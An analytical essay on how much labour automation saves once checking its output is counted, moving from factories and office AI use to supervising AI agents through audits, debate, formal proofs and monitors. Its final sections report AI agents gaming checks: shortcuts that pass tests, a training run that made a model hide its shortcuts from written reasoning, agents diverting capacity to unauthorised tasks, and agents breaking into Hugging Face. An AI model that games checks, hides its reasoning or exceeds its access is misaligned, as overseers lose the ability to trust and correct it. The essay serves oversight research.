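Valve makers shape blocks of metal with computer-controlled machine tools. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) surveyed 212 American valve plants, about half of all those with more than 20 employees, for *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* Each plant reported how long its main product took to make in 1997 and 2002. During setup, an operator programs the machine, loads its cutting tools and makes a test piece. The machine then runs, and afterwards someone inspects the valve. One person usually tends each machine, so machine time is also a fair measure of labour.

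| Stage | Average fall, as reported | Average fall, converted | Fall at the median plant | Plants with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 68% | about 49% | about 36% | 33% |
| Running | 37% | about 31% | about 17% | 38% |
| Inspection | 33% | about 28% | none | 69% |

The reported averages seem to be differences in logarithms, because some plants' "percentage" falls exceed 100%, and the next column gives them as ordinary percentages. Setup took almost half of production time in 1997, so labour per valve fell by roughly 40% on average. The typical plant saved less, because a few very large improvements raised the averages.

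New machines account for a good part of this. A newer machine can do more kinds of cutting, so a plant needs fewer machines to make the same valve. Bartel and colleagues estimate that plants that upgraded this way typically used 1.7 fewer machines, which cut setup time by about a third and running time by about a fifth.

Automation also reduced the work of checking. Employees used to measure each valve by hand, often to a thousandth of an inch, but automatic sensors can now compare it with the design. Plants that installed sensors cut inspection time but not setup time, while better cutting machines shortened setup and running but not inspection. A better manager would probably have shortened every stage, so the new equipment is the more likely cause of the savings.

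The survey covered time at the machine for one product and left out the people who repair the machines and design the valves. Plants that bought the new equipment also moved from catalogue products to valves made to order, which need more design work and more frequent setups. Miller and Vollmann blamed this kind of variety for growing overhead. A plant could therefore earn more from its new machines while saving less labour in total than the figures for a single valve suggest. Plants that introduced technical training cut their times further, but nobody subtracted the hours employees spent in training from the time saved.

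### Robots in Spanish factories

A firm's total head count includes the maintenance staff, programmers and inspectors that the valve study missed. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. It compared firms that adopted robots with firms that did not, and gave more weight to the non-adopters that most resembled the adopters beforehand.

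Within four years, robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% and its number of jobs by about 10%, so the firm needed 8–12% fewer workers for the same output. This is a net saving, because the head count includes every employee who programs, watches or repairs a robot. The saving doesn't account for contractors who install and service the robots, or for the price of the robots. Labour costs as a share of the value of production fell by 5–7 percentage points.

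So the firms saved labour on each product but still hired more people, because they sold more. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, also distinguishes labour saved per task from total employment. An organisation may use the hours it saves on each review to take on more projects, so the paper compares the labour needed for the same workload before drawing any conclusion about jobs.

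The Spanish firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50% by 2016, while those that never adopted them cut more than 20%. This gap probably overstates the effect of robots, because the adopters were larger and more productive even before they bought robots and probably would have grown faster anyway. Koch and colleagues corrected for the differences they could observe, but they could not fully rule out that firms bought robots because they expected more orders. In that case, some of the hiring would have happened without robots.

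Some of the adopters' growth came at their competitors' expense. When firms with robots make half of an industry's sales, the other firms lose an estimated 10% of their jobs. This harms the people who lose those jobs, but the harm is not oversight work, and the industry as a whole may still produce more with less labour.

### So-so automation

Automation can save money and still do little good. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two effects on the demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. The displacement effect lowers demand because people lose the work they used to do. The productivity effect raises demand because production becomes cheaper, so customers buy more or have money left to spend on other things, and producing those takes labour.

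The displacement effect can be large even when the saving is tiny, because a firm will replace a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and consider them a greater threat to employment and wages than highly productive ones.

The hypothetical office, for example, needs 2,310 fewer hours of work a month, about 14 full-time jobs. After the higher pay of its specialists and the cost of missed errors, it saves only about $7,000 of the $150,000 it used to spend, and it still has to pay for software. If it passed the whole $7,000 on to its customers and they spent it on services at $30 an hour, they would pay for about 230 hours of new work, a tenth of the hours lost. If the office had saved $120,000 and passed it all on, they would pay for 4,000 hours.

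Heavy oversight work is one reason automation can turn out so-so. The machine takes over the task, but most of the money saved goes to paying the people who look after it. This oversight is a cost to the firm, but it also provides employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that new tasks raise the demand for labour when people do them better than machines, and oversight can be such a task.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower American employment growth over three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry-level data, which cannot show how much of the new work was oversight.

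### Hours saved with AI

Few studies of office work with AI have both a measure of time saved and an independent record of hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys and payroll records for 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. Chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working time, roughly one hour of a 37-hour week. Two years after chatbots arrived, the data showed no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of eleven exposed occupations, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

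About 8% of the workers had new tasks because of AI, including some who did not use it themselves. Some of these tasks were oversight, such as checking chatbot output, and others were new uses of AI. The hour saved each week evidently did not shorten the working week. It may have gone into those tasks, into doing the old work better or into longer breaks, but payroll records don't show which. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI to draft text and few had agents that could finish a task.

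Scientists now report much larger savings. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

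A longer backlog can be useful, because a laboratory with fifty ideas can test the best ten and may learn more than if it had only ten to choose from. But the time experiments take still limits how much faster research can go. If a study takes ten weeks of planning and thirty weeks of experiments, eliminating the planning makes it only a third faster. Scientists also have to sort the ideas, which takes longer when AI makes weak ones look plausible. The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

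Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* brings together several companies' surveys of office workers about the time they save with AI and the time they spend checking it. In a survey by Foxit, which sells document software, executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent four hours and 20 minutes validating its output. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending three hours and 50 minutes on validation. By these figures, executives gained 16 minutes a week and other users lost 14.

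That subtraction may count the checking twice. Someone who used to write a report in five hours and now needs two, including an hour of checking, would naturally say that AI saves three hours. Subtracting the hour of checking again would be wrong. Unless a survey question clearly refers to the time saved before checking, the results could mean a gain of four hours or almost none.

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, found a smaller burden, estimating that people lose about 37% of the time AI saves to correcting and rewriting poor output. In a survey by Sage, which sells accounting software, 48% of finance professionals spent at least 15 hours a week on verification. But verifying figures was a large part of their job before AI, and the survey has no earlier figure to show how many of those hours are new.

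### What people at 58 companies reported

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, from law firms and manufacturers to startups. Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), gives the results for uses of AI whose benefits the interviewees described clearly. Of these uses, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by relieving them of dull work, and 1% gave them more rest.

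Two-thirds of the companies had hired fewer people because of AI, but only two had cut jobs and laid off the people in them because of automation. Nine had cut back on outside contractors, many of them overseas, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100. On average, six startups estimated that they would need four times as many staff without AI. That estimate is hard to interpret because a startup that had to hire four times as many people might have attempted less.

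These answers suggest that most of the companies gained overall. Few people keep paying for tools that make them slower, and a company that stops replacing staff who leave must be getting the work done without them. The interviews did not compare hours, though, and employees had reasons to hide the time they saved. One executive found that staff would not admit AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at the firms he had invested in were effectively working half days. Such savings do not appear in a company's accounts, so the company can wrongly conclude that AI has saved nothing.

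Oversight limited the saving at one company that introduced an AI tool for approving documents. Management hoped to double the output of its human reviewers and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers needed only two minutes per document, but others still took more than ten, and management considered giving out gift cards to speed them up. Huxiu does not report how many errors each group missed. If the slower reviewers were finding problems that the faster ones missed, the gift cards would have rewarded less thorough checking.

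Maintenance was also a concern at a large law firm, where the operations director considered using AI to build a recruitment dashboard to replace commercial software that cost $30–100 a month. At $60 an hour, 30 to 100 minutes of maintenance a month would cost as much as the subscription, so the firm kept buying the software. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's screens into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no staff who could help customers in all of them. In both cases, AI had made one step almost free, but the company decided against the project because of the work that would follow.

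However, most people who built their own software with AI were replacing manual work. In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) reports that of about 100 programs the researchers could categorise, 80% automated tasks like updating spreadsheets and chasing documents. Replacing an hour of daily copying is a much better use of a small program than replacing a cheap subscription.

The most valuable uses often involved reorganising work. Some companies moved staff to tasks that could not keep up with faster coding, such as code review, and others let one person handle a whole process that several had shared. Autor and colleagues found that two-thirds of the saving in clerks at the American bank came from reorganisation. Many companies have yet to reorganise. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most businesses have not worked out what to do after giving their staff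 AI tools. Companies may therefore eventually save more than they have so far.

### Firms that changed their minds

Some firms have brought people back after automating their work. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised to the staff.

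Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna was hiring so that some customers could reach a person, a much smaller change than abandoning automation, though many commentators treated it as a failure of AI.

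A saving can also disappear when prices change. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes cheap voice agents taking over routine calls such as password resets and payment reminders. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer request by 2030, as data centres become more expensive and AI companies stop subsidising their prices. That would be more than many offshore human agents cost. Such forecasts are uncertain because the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen quickly in the past. But if this one is right, a firm that has closed its call centre cannot easily reopen it.

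### Why surviving cases look good

Published failures are a poor guide to how often automation fails, because news outlets are more likely to report a reversal than a bank voice bot that works as planned. Surveys of firms that use automation have the opposite bias, because they miss firms that tried it and gave up. Anthropic interviewed its current customers, who are unlikely to include many that found Claude useless. Bartel and colleagues warn that their estimates apply only to plants that chose to buy the machines, and they could survey only plants still in business in 2002.

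To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 firms automate the same kind of work. Each firm saves $200,000 a year if the automation succeeds. If it fails, the firm loses $200,000 in the first year and then goes back to doing the work by hand.

| Firms that succeed | Total in the first year | Total over five years | Average saving among users in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +$12 million | +$76 million | $200,000 |
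| 50 | 0 | +$40 million | $200,000 |
| 20 | −$12 million | +$4 million | $200,000 |

A researcher who surveys users in the second year would find the same saving in every row, whether a fifth or four-fifths of the firms succeeded. A journalist could find at least twenty failures to write about in every row. Both would need a list of all the firms that had tried automation to tell which row applied.

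Selection also affects the true total, because failures cost money once and successes save it every year. Over five years, the 100 firms come out ahead if more than about one in six succeeds. Automation can therefore pay off well overall despite a high failure rate in the first year.

This works only if firms notice their losses and can reverse the decision cheaply. The Commonwealth Bank took about a month to reverse its decision. The US Navy took nine years to decide that its smaller crews had been a mistake, and years more to rebuild its crews. If each failing firm in the example took five years to stop, more than half of the firms would have to succeed for the total to be positive.

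Firms also have little reason to stop automating a task if somebody else bears the loss. A department that passes its mistakes to another department, or a company that leaves them to the public, can appear to gain from automation indefinitely. The case for trusting firms' own decisions is much weaker when the losses fall outside the firm.

### Poor AI work passed to colleagues

In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab published a survey about "workslop", their name for AI-made work that looks good but doesn't help get the task done, such as a polished report that makes no sense or code that doesn't fit with the rest of the program. Of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received some in the previous month, Accounting Today reports. About 40% of it came from colleagues at the same level, 18% went from employees to their managers,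 and 16% came from managers or others higher up.

The employees said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case of workslop, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each person affected. At $45 an hour, that is about four hours a month, or just over an hour and a half averaged over all employees. The Danish chatbot users saved around four and a half hours a month. If half of all employees used AI and saved that much, the average saving would be just over two hours a month, and the time spent dealing with workslop would offset most of it.

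That comparison is probably too pessimistic. Survey respondents had to remember how long they had spent and guess whether a colleague had used AI. They read a negative description and said whether they had received anything that fitted it. Most importantly, nobody asked them how much time they used to lose to bad reports colleagues wrote by hand, so the survey could not measure the increase. BetterUp also sells services to companies that worry about how their employees work. The survey is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but its estimates of the time lost are weak.

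The interviews for Anthropic point to the same problem. Some employees spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that heavy users send to colleagues. One user sent the IT department seven pages of instructions. According to Huxiu, the sender may spend seconds on such a message, while each recipient needs more than ten minutes to work out what it means. At ten minutes each, 30 recipients would spend five hours reading it. At one company, an employee announced in a group chat that they would not read colleagues' AI emails. This saves time, but the employee may miss something important.

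Managers can easily overlook this work because it does not appear in the sender's results. Neely (2026), in *Invisible work of AI adoption*, describes workshops in which staff said they spent more and more time correcting AI output and adapting general AI plans to their own teams. Neely, who advises companies on technology, suggests asking who made the output usable and whether anyone counted their time. The workshops produced no figures, but the questions are useful for any company that measures each employee's productivity separately.

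### Teachers and emergency services

Teachers have to decide whether students wrote their own homework. Software meant to detect AI writing can save some of this effort, but it also leads to false accusations. In 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a false alarm rate of 1% would have flagged about 750 of them wrongly. If a teacher needs two hours to look into each accusation and talk to the student, those false alarms would take 1,500 hours. Papers in which students had used AI would add to that total.

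A teacher can avoid some of this extra checking by having students write in class or explain their essays aloud. Both take time, although an oral exam may be worth holding anyway. AI also saves teachers time preparing lessons and worksheets. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, American teachers who used AI at least once a week estimated that it saved them almost six hours a week. For those teachers, the time saved could well exceed the time spent on extra checking. Teachers who do not use AI have only the extra checking, and they had no say in whether students began using chatbots.

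Driverless cars have made work for fire crews and police officers. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases in which the cars got in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or entering the scene of a fire. If each case delayed a crew of four by ten minutes, the department lost less than 40 hours of labour, which is trivial compared with the driving the cars replaced. But a count of hours doesn't measure the damage caused by the delays, which depends on what the crew was on its way to do, since a fire can spread a long way in ten minutes.

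Driverless cars also save emergency services work if they crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's analyses of its own driving show far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. One serious crash can occupy an ambulance, a fire engine and several police officers for an hour or more, so avoiding a few dozen crashes could save more public labour than all the recorded obstructions have used. These savings are harder for a fire chief to notice than a car blocking the road, because avoided crashes are never reported.

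### Software maintainers and AI-found flaws

Companies around the world build their products on open-source software that small groups of people maintain, often without pay. Anyone can now use AI to search this software for security flaws and send a report to the maintainers, who then have to check whether it is true.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided in January 2026 to stop paying for reports of security flaws because they were receiving so many worthless ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the reports were AI-written junk and that only one in twenty described a real vulnerability. If three maintainers spend half an hour each on a report, the project spends 30 hours for every real vulnerability, nearly all of it on reports that don't describe one. People submitted bad reports before AI, so AI accounts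 for only part of this wasted time.

Skilled use of AI, however, helped the same project. Later in 2025 a security researcher sent Stenberg a list of problems that AI tools had found in curl, and the maintainers made about 50 corrections as a result. Stenberg praised the reports. The researcher had evidently done some of the checking that the maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

Even accurate reports can arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, although maintainers may have fixed others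 without anyone updating the ledger. If each remaining flaw takes four hours to confirm and repair, the maintainers face about 19,500 hours of work, or a year's work for ten people.

Unlike checking false reports, most of that work would have been needed even without automation once the flaws came to light, because they were already in the software. Finding them early is also valuable, because attackers can search the same code with similar tools. At $60 an hour, a four-hour repair costs $240, so it is worth making whenever the flaw would otherwise cause more than $240 of damage on average. A serious flaw in software that runs on millions of computers would usually cause much more than that.

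The maintainers do the work, though, while the software's users benefit. Whoever runs the search can reduce the burden by confirming each flaw, sending the most dangerous ones first and including a repair that has already passed the project's tests. If this cut the maintainers' work from four hours to one per flaw, it would save them more than 14,000 hours on the flaws in the ledger. They would still have to read every repair, because a stranger's change to security code can introduce a new flaw.

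## What this implies for supervising capable AI agents

A firm can double the number of AI agents it runs in an afternoon, but its staff still have the same number of hours in which to check the results. Coverage, the share of the output that people can check, is

coverage = hours available for checking / (units of output × hours per check).

If output doubles and review hours stay fixed, the share people can review halves unless each hour covers twice as much. An engineer at Anthropic would need about 424 hours to read what the agents write in a week, so reading for 40 hours would cover about 9% of it. That share would fall to 5% after one more doubling of output and to just over 1% after three. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Most of these methods are designed to let people oversee more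 work per hour.

Coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to measurements cited in *ParallelPilot* (2026), while an adult reads about five. Keeping up with one agent that never paused would therefore take six to nine people. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined one test run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents given work by the main agent. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 16 weeks to read it all.

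*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. But only 38% said they relied on automated tests when reviewing that code, so many were not yet using one of the easiest ways to check more code per hour.

### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

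cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience.

A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Whoever approved the investment is responsible for it in the meantime. An experienced expert can often predict the outcome, but also charges more. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time a check takes but triples the hourly wage, each check costs 50% more.

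Firms automate a task when AI does it for less than a person would, and they can afford to check the result when checking costs less than they are willing to pay. Work therefore falls into four zones, depending on whether each condition holds.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

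Catalini and colleagues argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because people could judge the results in seconds. Longer and more consequential work, such as corporate strategy, is more likely to fall into the runaway risk zone, where a bad result can look good for years.

Firms may profit from working in that zone. Suppose an AI-written engineering report saves a firm $300, an expert's check costs $100, and one report in a hundred contains an error that does $20,000 of damage. A check that catches every error prevents an average of $200 of damage, so by Deming's rule it is worth doing. But if the firm pays for a quarter of the damage, an unchecked report costs it an average of $50. The firm then gains $250 per report without checks and $200 with them, while other people lose an average of $150 on each unchecked report. If the firm had to pay for all the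 damage, it would gain $100 per report without checks and $200 with them. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance.

### Does human checking have to stay expensive?

The theory depends on verification remaining slow and human while everything else gets cheaper, which is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, for example because a programmer writes an automated test for it, it no longer counts as verification in the theory but as ordinary work that AI can do. The remaining verification is whatever nobody has yet automated, so it will always look like a bottleneck, even if there is less of it every year.

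In the model, AI can also check AI, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion because the checker and the agent may make the same mistakes. They model this with a large penalty for shared errors, which they do not estimate from data. If the true penalty is small, verification gets cheaper along with automation, and most of the runaway risk zone becomes safe.

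Another assumption in the model is that output people lack the resources to verify adds nothing to production and builds up as hidden risk. This makes unchecked work look worse than it usually is. In the hypothetical office, 99% of the unchecked cases are correct and still valuable.

Some checks will stay slow. More computing power may improve forecasts, but a board still can't know today whether a ten-year plan will succeed. Firms bought plans from human consultants without being able to verify them either. Agents make the problem worse mainly by producing many more plans and making them look more convincing.

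### When firms buy too little verification

Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms verify too little whenever they bear only part of the damage. The result is less simple in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026), which models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to measure. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

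A firm can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding for the agent. The cost rises with the square of the effort, so cutting the agent's incentive to a quarter costs four times as much as halving it.

With a fixed amount of AI capacity, firms may buy either too much verification or too little. When one firm verifies more, its agents do more useful work. When all firms do so, they compete for the workers needed alongside the agents, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable. Because the agents in the model care partly about profit, they go back to diverting some capacity from useful work, so each firm gets less from verification than it expected. Without shared risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. But verification also protects other firms from the shared loss, and firms buy too little of it when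 this protection outweighs the effect on wages.

Pinter also found that people gain if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. The firms then have slightly less capacity but lose less of it to diversion, so useful output hardly changes and the shared risk falls.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, and instead asked four AI models for estimates. Their central answers implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly probability of a shared loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. These estimates are opinions, and some of the more pessimistic scenarios implied a probability above 60%. Pinter's model is more useful for showing which harms justify a rule. If an agent's diversion hurts only its owner, the owner has good reason to pay for checks. The owner has too little reason to pay for them if the diversion can harm others, as when OpenAI's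 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### AI reviewers

An AI critic reads another model's work and lists possible mistakes, so a person does not have to find them all without help. OpenAI researchers tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

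Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Anthropic's engineers make five times as many changes as they did in December 2025. If a team increases its changes that much and each review takes as long as before, reviewing takes 50–75% of its working hours. *The End of Code Review* argues that human review is no longer worthwhile, because AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find.

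Suppose that one change in ten has a fault that would cost $1,000, and that a $10 human review catches half of the faults. The review saves $50 on average. If an AI reviewer has already removed 90% of the faults, the human review saves only $5, which is less than it costs, so the team should drop it. But if each fault would cost $100,000, the human review still saves $500. The argument for dropping human review is therefore convincing for most code but weak for a payment system. It also assumes that people catch the same share of the remaining faults. They may catch a smaller share, because these faults are harder to find, or a larger one, if these are faults that AI tends to overlook and people notice.

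*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote the scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. The operator had no training in software engineering and could not read the code, so they relied on AI reviewers. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it without having seen the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried each change in a private copy of the system before approving it. For difficult decisions, the operator got independent advice from several companies' models. The operator also checked the tests by recreating a fault and confirming that the test failed.

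Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. But several checks gave false reassurance. Monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nobody received an error. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, which left missing checks out of the total. Another monitor classified slow but legitimate work as a failure and repeatedly "repaired" it, which disrupted the business.

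The case has no comparison group or count of hours, so it can't show whether the reviewers saved labour compared with hiring a programmer. It does show that a person can run a complicated system without reading its code. The operator's work moved to deciding what each check had established, which also takes time and skill.

AI can also direct people to the work most worth checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system needed about a quarter less review, which a firm could easily miss if it compared only accuracy.

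Pilditch and colleagues built a tool that does something similar for long records of agents' work. AI models label what the agents were doing at each stage, and every label links to the original text. For the 13-million-token run, the labels showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. A reviewer can learn this in far less than 16 weeks. But Pilditch and colleagues warn that an AI judge produces more text to interpret and can be overconfident, and that several judges can agree and still be wrong.

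### Random audits

A random audit can measure how often agents go wrong, and the hours it takes don't grow with their output. If 1% of an agent's tasks contain a serious error, carefully checking 300 random tasks has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This is true whether the agent did 10,000 tasks or ten million. At ten minutes per task, the audit takes 50 hours.

Audits are much less useful against rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 is seriously wrong, reaching the same confidence takes about 30,000 examinations, or 5,000 hours. An audit also does nothing about errors outside the sample. A firm that examines a random 9% of its agents' actions has at most a 9% chance of catching an action that deletes its customer database, and may catch it too late to prevent the damage.

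Auditing can also discourage bad behaviour if developers use the results in training. If an agent gains one point from a shortcut and the auditor examines one task in a hundred, the penalty for a detected shortcut must exceed 100 points to deter the agent. If auditors recognise only half of the shortcuts they examine, the penalty must exceed 200. Such a penalty also teaches the agent to prefer shortcuts that auditors do not recognise.

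### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw when a rival model points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved how much human effort this can save in principle. In one version, the first model writes out every step of its reasoning. The second identifies one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, consulting a person if the step requires human judgement. The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however long the reasoning is. In an example from the paper, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the two models disagree about whether a study is seriously flawed, people judge only that study.

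*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge of a debate can check a calculation with m simple logical steps by reading only log₂ m + 3 bits. A billion steps would take 33 bits: 30 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and checking a logical step takes no judgement, whereas one step in a legal argument might take an expert an hour to check.

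A constant number of human judgements can also be very large. Since people do not always agree, the 2023 paper includes a version in which each human judgement is probabilistic. The number of judgements then grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements can affect the final answer. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes roughly 20 million judgements when K is 1. A practical system would need far fewer. If K grows as fast as the square root of the number of steps, the theorem offers no saving.

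In this scheme, people judge debates only while the models are in training. Afterwards, the first model's answer stands unless the second finds a flaw. The hours of human judgement therefore depend on how much training the models need rather than how much work they do later, so coverage is no longer a problem if the training works.

The theorem about debate applies only if a person could check all of the reasoning, given enough time, and the models predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work without these conditions, or when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

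A dishonest model may also be able to hide an error from its rival. For example, it could claim that a huge number is prime and split that claim into thousands of smaller ones, each ruling out factors in one range. Only one of these may be false, but the rival would have to factor the number to find it, which can be practically impossible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes having the rival estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead. All of these results are mathematical and don't measure how long real judges would take.

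### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proofs can reduce human checking further, where they apply. Someone states in a formal language what a program must do, an AI writes a proof that the program does it, and a proof checker checks every step. People then only have to read the statement and trust the checker, without reading the proof or trusting the AI that wrote it.

Such proofs used to be impractical for nearly all software because they took so much work. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it found.

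At 20 person-years each, 123 proofs would take 2,460 person-years, but this exaggerates the saving because the seL4 proof covers much more of what the software is supposed to do. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the programs give the right answers. Even so, work that only a few specialised teams could take on is now practical for ordinary software.

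The remaining human work is deciding what to prove. A proof that a payroll program never crashes is little help if the program pays the wrong people. If an agent also writes the formal statement, it may choose one that is easy to prove and leaves out what matters, so a person still has to read the statement carefully. Nobody can write a complete formal statement of what makes a good business strategy or a considerate reply to a patient.

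### Monitors that look inside the model

Software can monitor every step an agent takes, using only computing time. Many monitors read the agent's actions or written reasoning. Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which may reveal something the model is taking into account but does not write down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such translation is proving tractable. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

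People still have to investigate the alerts that monitors raise. If a monitor watches 100,000 sessions a week and flags 1% of the harmless ones, investigating the false alarms at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or the work of about four full-time employees. This work doubles when the number of sessions doubles, unless the false alarm rate halves or another AI investigates most alerts.

### Errors that pass the check

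Factory inspection is a poor guide to supervising agents in one important respect, because checking an agent's work can make its errors harder to see, while inspecting a valve has no such effect on its cracks. Training rewards any work that passes the check, including work that is wrong in ways the check misses. Such errors can become more common even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

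*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

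Hidden errors also undermine Deming's rule, which requires a known error rate. Suppose 5% of an agent's results are wrong and the check catches 80% of those, so the firm sees an error rate of 4%. After the agent is trained to pass the check, 5% of its results are still wrong, but the check catches only 20% of them. The firm now sees an error rate of 1% and may decide to check less. To avoid this, it needs some checks that aren't used in training, such as hidden tests or thorough examinations by experts.

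Factories can also gain a lot from a second inspector if the two make different mistakes. If each of two checkers misses 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 5.5% do. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. In the healthcare project, the agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it. Models from different companies can also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

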